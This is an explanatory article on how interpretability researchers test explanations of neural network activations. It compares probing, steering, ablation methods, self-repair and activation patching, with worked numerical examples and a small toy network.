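# Building activations from scratch to test explanations of neural networks

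## What a sufficiency test asks

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and an automatic training procedure sets the constants in those steps. Nobody designs what the steps compute, and the people who train a network mostly do not know. Researchers therefore look at the intermediate results and propose explanations of them, such as that one vector holds the name of a city or that another indicates whether a sentence is true. Such an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, or it can correctly describe information that the network never uses.

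One demanding way to test an explanation of a neural network is to replace real activations in the running network with values computed only from the explanation, then check whether the network still behaves the same. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reason in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that if an explanation of a network's behaviour is sufficient, researchers should be able to build replacement parts from it. The alternatives of ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing also involve changing the network's activations and observing its output, so it is easy to credit one of the four tests with a conclusion that only another can support.

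### Activations, interventions and the logit difference

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and token position for a given input. In GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the main activation at each position has 768 numbers.

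A transformer layer does not hand on a fresh vector. It reads the current one, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, with some rescaling steps left out, as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's own vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other token positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what that layer then computes at each position separately. Later layers get information from earlier ones only through these sums, so a single activation holds many pieces of information at once. For a prompt about where the Colosseum is, it may hold the language of the prompt, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location.

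An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an activation during a run. The network computes as usual up to some layer, the researcher overwrites the vector there, and the remaining layers use the new vector. Since nothing else differs from the unmodified run, any change in the output comes from the overwrite.

Researchers then need to measure how much the output changed. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. One measure is the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used it on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 Small scored the right name about 3.5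 higher than the wrong one on average, which means odds of $e^{3.5}$, or about 33 to 1. An intervention that reduces the difference to 0 leaves the model with no preference between the two names.

The probability of "Mary" is a less consistent measure than the logit difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference changes by roughly the same amount in both cases, because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. It also ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the model's expectation that some name comes next. However, an intervention can shift the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, and simply damaging the model can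 have this effect, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual scores as well.

### Why decoding a concept is not enough

Researchers usually start explaining an activation without intervening on the network. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activation, and check its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the network uses it. This is evidence of association, the lowest rung on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation.

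Barez and colleagues describe three ways a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. It may detect something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. It may find information that no later layer uses. If it is powerful enough, it may fit noise. Even when two probes succeed for the right reason, their scores are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but did not conclude from this which of the two shapes the activations more.

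In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) show a gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses. They trained a vision model, whose tokens are image patches, to count black shapes in simple images. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing shapes, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying a patch's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images, but the images were artificial and the study used a single small network.

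Language models give similar results. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer's activation vector found the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model had answered wrongly, which is 37 times the chance rate. A language model's own output step is nearly a linear readout of the same vector, so the vector contained the right answer, but the model's readout scored a different answer higher.

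Interventions can also separate the features a probe reads that affect the model's answer from those that have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a trained model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and separately by how sensitive the logit difference between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%,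 and removing random features flipped 1%.

The 27% probably makes the contrast look sharper than it is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only features 8.5%. They had also picked the shared features partly for their influence on this output, so some advantage was to be expected. Even so, a large weight in the probe is a poor guide to a feature's effect on the answer.

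Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by other means such as interventions.

### Sufficient locations and sufficient descriptions

Once researchers do intervene, there are two different things they might show to be sufficient.

The first is a location. Take the activation that the network computed at some layer and position on input A, insert it at the same place while the network runs on input B, and see whether the output becomes the one for A. If it does, the place is a sufficient location for whatever distinguishes A from B: its activation, once inserted, is enough to produce the behaviour. Nobody has to understand the vector to get this result. Huang and Chang's middle-layer patches are a case in point, since copying them moved the count while the probes could barely say what they contained. (The effect was also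 partial. In an image of four shapes, copying in three of them never restored the full count.)

The second is a description of the activation. The researcher builds a vector from the description and inserts it into the network. The description is sufficient when $f(\hat{h})$ shows the same behaviour as $f(h)$, where $f$ is the part of the network after the insertion point, $h$ is the real activation and $\hat{h}$ is the constructed one. A constructed activation contains only what the description supplies and anything added by the rule or model that turns the description into a vector, whereas a copied activation contains everything in the original, including whatever the researcher has overlooked.

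So finding a sufficient location does not establish a sufficient description of what it encodes. Copying a vector could transfer the answer "Rome" whether the vector encodes the city or encodes the landmark and later layers look up the city. A researcher who believes it encodes the city has therefore not yet tested that belief by copying the vector.

A reconstructed activation can be numerically close to the original without producing the same behaviour. Probes usually predict features from activations. Shen and colleagues did the reverse, predicting activations from named features such as syntax, word meaning and speaker identity, and measured the share of the variation left unexplained. This comes close to building an activation from a description, but they inserted nothing into the model, and they describe the method as observational. It therefore doesn't show whether later layers use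 the unexplained variation.

To find out, one has to run the network on the reconstruction. Barez and colleagues give a common score for this, which uses the model's loss (its average prediction error):

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activation wiped out and 3.2 with the reconstruction in its place. The recovery is then $(3.2-5.0)/(3.0-5.0)$, or 90%. Wiping out the activation in a way that raises the loss more would give the same reconstruction a higher recovery.

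A description can also be sufficient but partly false, however accurate the reconstruction is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this argument about systems that put an activation into words and then rebuild it from those words. For example, a text might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all that the reconstruction needs, so the second could be wrong without making the rebuilt vector any worse. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that each claim in the text is true.

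### Necessity

A component, or a piece of information, is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Barez and colleagues score necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before. If removing a component cuts a logit difference from 3.5 to 0.7, the component's necessity score is 0.8.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that a component can be sufficient without being necessary, and necessary without being sufficient. In the first, either of two components can produce the answer alone, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In the second, the answer requires both components, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Redundancy like that in the first circuit is common in transformers, so a network may have used a component even if the behaviour survives its removal.

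Both kinds of result hold only for the behaviour measured and the inputs tested. They are also usually a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit, meaning a set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour.

### Replacing an activation and adding to it

Steering is another popular intervention, and it is easy to mistake for a sufficiency test. A researcher picks a direction $v$, often the average activation on one kind of input minus the average on another, and adds a multiple of it to the activation:

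$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A direction computed from requests that a model refuses and similar ones that it accepts can make the model refuse much more or much less when added to $h$. This is evidence that the direction influences refusal. But the sum still contains $h$, so later layers still have access to everything else the network had computed about the request.

Suppose the real activation is $(3, -1, 2)$, and a researcher thinks the second number represents refusal. Steering with $v = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 4$ gives $(3, 3, 2)$, and the model refuses. It may refuse only because the first number marks the request as a question about medicine. The researcher can't learn this from the steering experiment, because it leaves the first number unchanged. To replace the activation, the researcher has to choose all three numbers, and "refusal is 3" specifies only the second. The other two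 could be set to their averages over many inputs, for instance. If the refusal depended on the first number being 3, it may then disappear.

Many interventions lie between the two. Subspace patching, for example, copies the part of an activation along one or a few directions and keeps the rest. When Tiwari and colleagues removed their shared features, this took out only 5.7% of the length of the residual stream vector on average. That suits a study of which features matter, but it doesn't test whether those features are enough.

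### The four tests

The four tests differ in how much real activation they leave in the run. Roughly from most to least:

- Ablation removes the information in one activation, by zeroing it, averaging it or randomly swapping it, and keeps everything else that the network computed on the input.
- Activation patching copies an activation recorded in one run (the source run) into another (the base run), including whatever in it nobody has explained.
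- Causal scrubbing replaces every activation with one recorded on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, so that only the content named in the explanation stays fixed.
- The constructed-activation test inserts a vector computed from a formula, a list of features or a text, and keeps nothing recorded from a run on the input.

### A small network for comparing the tests

In a real language model, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell when a test result is misleading. A network small enough to write out in full avoids this problem. The one below adapts a three-number example by Makelov and colleagues.

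The input has two parts: a sign $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a strength $m$, which is 1 or 2. They are independent and balanced, so all four combinations are equally common. The network computes a hidden vector of four numbers and then an output:

$$h = (s,\; s \cdot m,\; s,\; 0) \qquad\qquad y = h_1 + h_2 + 4h_4$$

| $s$ | $m$ | $h$ | $y$ | $s \cdot y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
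| +1 | 2 | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, −1, −1, 0) | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | (−1, −2, −1, 0) | −3 | 3 |

The output $y$ is always $2s$ or $3s$. We can treat $y$ as a logit difference, the score for "plus" minus the score for "minus". Then $s \cdot y$ is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, and its mean over the four inputs is 2.5.

On ordinary inputs, only the first two coordinates affect the output. The first carries the sign, and the second carries the sign and the strength together. The network writes a perfect copy of the sign into the third coordinate but never reads it, so a probe there would always recover the sign even though that coordinate has no effect on $y$. The output depends heavily on the fourth coordinate, with a weight of 4, but that coordinate is zero on every input. It is a dormant route, a computation that an intervention can trigger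 but ordinary inputs never do.

The four vectors in the table are also the network's whole natural distribution, the range and combinations of activations that occur without intervention. A vector can fall outside this distribution even when each coordinate has a value it sometimes takes naturally. For example, no input produces $(1, -1, 1, 0)$, because the first two coordinates always share a sign.

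## Removing activations: ablation and what it shows about necessity

Ablation tests whether a network needs a component, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention step). The later layers still need a vector as input, so the researcher has to replace the component's output with other numbers. Several of the misleading results below come from the choice of those numbers.

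### Four replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $A(x)$ for the component's activation on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ for the network's output on $x$ when the value $a$ replaces that activation. With $X'$ for a randomly drawn other input, the four main types of ablation are:

| Ablation | Output of the ablated network | What it means if the behaviour survives |
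|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M_A(x, 0)$ | The behaviour needs nothing from the component, not even the part that is the same on every input |
| Mean | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | The behaviour doesn't need the component to vary around its average |
| Resampling | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | The component's value on an unrelated input works just as well |
| Optimal | $M_A(x, a^*)$ | At least one fixed value works just as well |

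The optimal value is the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\right)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal output and $L$ measures how far the ablated output is from it. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks.

None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so each removes all the information the component carried about that input. Zero ablation can also remove a constant that later layers rely on. For example, a neuron that has the value 5 on every input carries no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that value, in which case zeroing the neuron will disrupt them.

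### Redwood Research's case for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations a researcher can resample without affecting the network's behaviour. On this view, "this component does not matter" should mean that the component's information about the particular input does not matter. Resampling tests this claim by breaking the link between the component and the input while keeping the component's values in their usual range.

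The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* objects that zero and mean ablation can take the network outside its natural distribution, since the average of many natural activations need not resemble any of them. Both methods can also shift the output in an arbitrary direction. If setting an irrelevant component to its mean makes the network's outputs larger, mean ablation will seem to hurt performance on data where the outputs are already too high and improve it where they are too low.

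The third objection is that later layers may depend on the component's variation. Suppose a network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts so that the network learns to work without them. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when M2 is off it uses M3 and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 gives the network wrong information, and performance drops.

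Li and Janson would read this example differently, because they want to know how well the network could have performed without the component. Resampling shows that the network uses M2, but the other methods show that it could have performed almost as well without it. Both findings are correct, but "M2 is important" could mean either that the network uses M2 or that it needs M2 to perform well.

Mean ablation remains in use partly because it is an easier test to pass. *Causal Scrubbing*'s requirements include a resampling condition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper uses mean ablation and argues that the resulting loss of rigour is "not so bad".

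### Removing a component and removing everything else

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary. Researchers also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores sufficiency with a ratio called faithfulness, which works like loss recovery but uses a measure such as the logit difference in place of the loss. The score is 1 if the circuit alone matches the whole model, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Ablating the circuit instead should give a score near 0.

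A circuit may be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much. On average, ablating the task's own circuit lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points more under one circuit-finding method, and 5.4 more under another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which seem to be necessary for almost everything. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks.

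### Self-repair

An important component can look unimportant because later layers make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the top answer's logit at the model's final readout. They compared this with how much that logit fell when they resampled the layer's output and let later layers respond.

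For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the leading answer's logit by less than the loss of that layer's direct effect would. It should have lowered the logit by at least as much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

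Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where DE is the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and resampling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head it could be negligible on one token, and on another so large that removing the head improved the prediction.

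Some self-repair doesn't replace the lost function. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the final readout. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. They call another part anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the first component looks less than a third as important as it is.

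Papers from 2026 disagree about how much self-repair comes from dormant backups and how much from opposition already present in the intact network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for dormant backups, using the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification (IOI). Ablating the three GPT-2 Small heads that mainly supply the right name changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, before and after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at identifying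 the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for standing opposition. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons by steps and measured the contribution $E_r$ of 81 later directions:

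$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite answer's signal. If a backup switched on when the signal disappeared, a plot of the response against $\lambda$ would bend. For 68 of the 81 directions, the plot was a sloping straight line. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so the direction pushed against the signal in proportion to its strength. On this account, ablation only releases a counterweight that was already active. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 Small also gave sloping straight lines, all with negative slopes.

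Each account has some support. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even on ordinary text with no ablation. That fits the idea of standing opposition, although GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in one model, Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copied words suppressed less.

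A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a component. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component still tends to have a noticeable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that 30% of a large effect is still fairly large. The risk of overlooking a component is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks where the repair may be nearly total.

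### Damage from the replacement itself

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows how badly "removal" can describe what zero ablation does. The dose of any replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on a true statement and its false counterpart, and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's activation minus the current one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so $m = 4$. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of $2(4-0)/(2-6) = -2$, which is twice the opposite answer's signal. On the false statement the dose is $2(4-0)/(6-2) = +2$, which doubles the correct signal. In neither case has the signal gone. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but individual pairs can still be far off.

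Li and Janson separate the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which is what researchers want to measure. Spoofing is the effect of the new value, which may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or may be so inconsistent with the other activations that later layers produce nonsense. Resampling can also cause spoofing, since it can produce unnatural combinations such as $(1, -1, 1, 0)$ in the small four-number network.

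Optimal ablation gives the lowest damage of any replacement that is independent of the input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. The best constant also carries no information about the input, so any extra damage under another method must be spoofing.

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage under the standard methods. The percentages also imply that resampling typically did more damage than mean ablation, although Redwood Research prefers resampling partly because it stays closer to the natural distribution.

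Optimal ablation doesn't require $a^*$ to stay within the natural distribution, so the search could find a value that preserves the behaviour through a normally inactive route. High damage is therefore good evidence that the network needs the component's information, as long as the search came close to the best value. Low damage is less conclusive, because such a route or self-repair could also produce it.

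### Circuit scores depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated the IOI circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. The original evaluation replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their mean activations, at particular token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that this score fell when they used resampled activations instead of means or ablated at every token position, and rose when they ablated connections between components instead of whole outputs. When they ablated connections at particular token positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, the median score was well over 100%. Other combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

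The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75 + 200)/2$, or 138%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average looked good even though the circuit did not explain many of the prompts.

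No single ablation method gives the true circuit in every case. Miller and colleagues compared zero ablation with resampling on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't count. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three matched the resampling circuit perfectly. Which circuit is right depends on whether working out token positions is part of the task.

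Later work suggests that the choice of replacement matters less when the effect is very large. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that infers from examples that it should add 1 to every sum. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test problem, whether the ablation was zero, mean or more targeted. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held under both zero and mean ablation. But *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. One set of heads in a Llama model scored well when kept alone, but removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how its results change with the replacement and does not assume that one circuit exists regardless of the replacement. This seems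 the better practice, since you can't tell from a single faithfulness score how much of it is due to the ablation method.

### What a clean result licenses

Suppose ablating an attention head destroys a behaviour and ablating similar heads does not. Suppose also that mean, resampling and optimal ablation agree, and that unrelated tasks survive. A researcher can then conclude that, on inputs like these, the behaviour depends on information that the head supplies. This is a causal conclusion, and it rests on assumptions that papers rarely state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. (They chose the ten deliberately, so the count doesn't estimate how common this is.)

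The result still doesn't show what the information is. Suppose the researcher believes that the head's output encodes the name "Mary". Ablating the head removes the name and any other information in the output, such as the name's position in the sentence. The behaviour would fail in the same way if the head encoded only the position. None of the four formulas includes the researcher's description, so the result would be the same even if the description were wrong or incomplete.

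Ablating only the part of the activation that the description covers is more informative. If the behaviour then fails, the described part is necessary. But the undescribed part was present whenever the behaviour worked, so the behaviour may have needed that too. The circuit version of the test has the same limitation, because the components inside the circuit keep their real activations, including any unexplained parts.

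## Copying activations between runs: activation patching

Ablation can show that a behaviour needs something in an activation, but not what that something does. Activation patching replaces the activation with one recorded on a second input, which the researcher chooses. The researcher can then predict what the output should become, rather than only that it should get worse.

### A patch step by step

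Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts of equal length, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A patch takes three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves one activation, such as the residual stream at layer 10 on the last token of the landmark's name.
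2. In the base run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again. The researcher overwrites the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and the remaining layers compute as usual.

The usual score is the fraction of the logit difference that the patch recovers:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

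Here LD is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 5 in the source run, −3 in the base run and 3 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered $(3+3)/(5+3)$, or 75%, of the difference between the base and source runs. Researchers typically repeat this for every layer, position or attention head and plot the scores.

We can check the map for the small four-number network by hand. Take the source input $s=+1, m=2$, where $y=3$, and the base input $s=-1, m=1$, where $y=-2$. Copying only the first coordinate from the source run into the base run gives $(1,-1,-1,0)$ and $y=0$, which recovers 40% of the gap between the two outputs. Copying only the second recovers 60%. Copying only the third recovers nothing, even though a probe on that coordinate predicts the sign perfectly.

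### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether a location is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the location is necessary. (Noising with an unrelated prompt as the source is the same thing as resampling ablation.)

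The two directions can disagree about the same component. This happens in the two circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda use to separate sufficiency from necessity, where a component C depends on two others, A and B:

| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

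Denoising one component at a time therefore misses A in the AND circuit, and noising misses it in the OR circuit. In transformers, an attention head and an earlier head it relies on form something like an AND, and a head and its backup form something like an OR.

Denoising also tends to find the last component in a chain. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. In the extreme case, copying the final layer's vector at the last token always restores the answer, since the model's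 prediction is computed from that vector.

A location is also sufficient only given what the two prompts share. "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" should both be completed with a country. A component that makes the model answer with a country has the same effect in both runs, so patching between them won't detect it. A successful denoising patch shows that the activation can change the answer from one country to the other in a run where the model would have named a country anyway.

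### What else the patch copies

Because a patch copies the whole activation, understood or not, its success confirms the location and not the researcher's description of what is there.

In the small network, copying the whole hidden vector from the source to the base changes $y$ from −2 to 3, a recovered fraction of 1. Suppose one researcher believes the output depends on the sign in the first two coordinates, and another believes it depends on the sign in the third. Both correctly predict that the patch will succeed, but the second researcher is wrong about the coordinate. Both may also have overlooked the strength $m$. The output is 3 and not 2 because the patch copied $m$ along with the sign.

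*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes the method as a way to find where information "becomes causally effective during inference". This may be a place where the model routes or collects information it computed elsewhere.

Better-matched prompts narrow down what a patch could have copied. A patch between $(s=+1, m=1)$ and $(s=-1, m=1)$ can't transfer a difference in strength, because the strength is the same in both. In the Mary-and-John task (IOI), a researcher can change the names and keep the sentence structure, or swap the order of the names and keep who gives the milk to whom. Patches between such pairs show which differences an activation carries. But natural prompts rarely differ in only one respect. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country and age, and a patch between them transfers whatever the activation holds about all three.

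Researchers can instead copy only part of the activation, but Makelov and colleagues showed that such subspace patches can succeed through a route that is normally dormant. This may be less of a problem for whole activations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested four unmodified models and found no successful whole-activation patch that relied heavily on individual later neurons leaving their normal range. However, their check would miss abnormal combinations of normal values. To test the description, a researcher has to insert a value computed from it, for example with a fitted formula.

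### Different corruptions and metrics find different locations

The map also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda either replaced the key words with similar ones or added random noise to the key words' vectors. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and patched MLP outputs. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was barely noticeable when they replaced words. The noise peak was 2 to 5 times as high, depending on how many layers they patched together.

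On IOI, the choice of corruption changed whether a location looked sufficient. In GPT-2 Small, three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and a group of earlier heads largely determines what they do. Restoring this earlier group recovered 104% of the logit difference when the corruption was a replaced name, but only 49% when it was noise. This seems to be because noise also disrupts the name movers. On ordinary prompts, they gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one, and restoring the earlier heads did not correct this. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

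Even the choice of which word to corrupt matters. Patching missed most of the name movers when the second "John" was corrupted, but almost every variant of the method found all three when the two names at the start of the sentence were corrupted. These results are consistent because each corruption removes different information, and patching can only trace the information that was removed.

The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of patching at the last token of the subject's name and at its middle tokens. With noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured the probability of the right answer, but 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference. Measuring probability can also hide components that harm performance. In the corrupted IOI runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could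 lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Probability therefore did not reveal one head that pushes against the right name, but the logit difference showed it clearly.

### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

The best-known patching result is about where a language model stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which is denoising with a noise-corrupted prompt. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, which lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that MLPs in the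 middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by editing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, changes one MLP layer so that the subject's vector retrieves a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers and on the last subject token, which matched the tracing results. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

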